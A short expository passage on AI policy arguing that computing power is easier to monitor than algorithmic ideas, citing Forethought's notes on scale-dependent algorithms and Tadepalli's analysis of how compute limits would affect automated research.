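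Computing power may be easier to monitor than ideas. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the importance of scale-dependent inventions is moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail without limits on computing power. Tadepalli's analysis also supports restricting the computing power that companies use for research. If automated research needs many large experiments, this restriction would slow it considerably. If small experiments are enough, research could keep accelerating under the limit, and regulators would have much less to observe.
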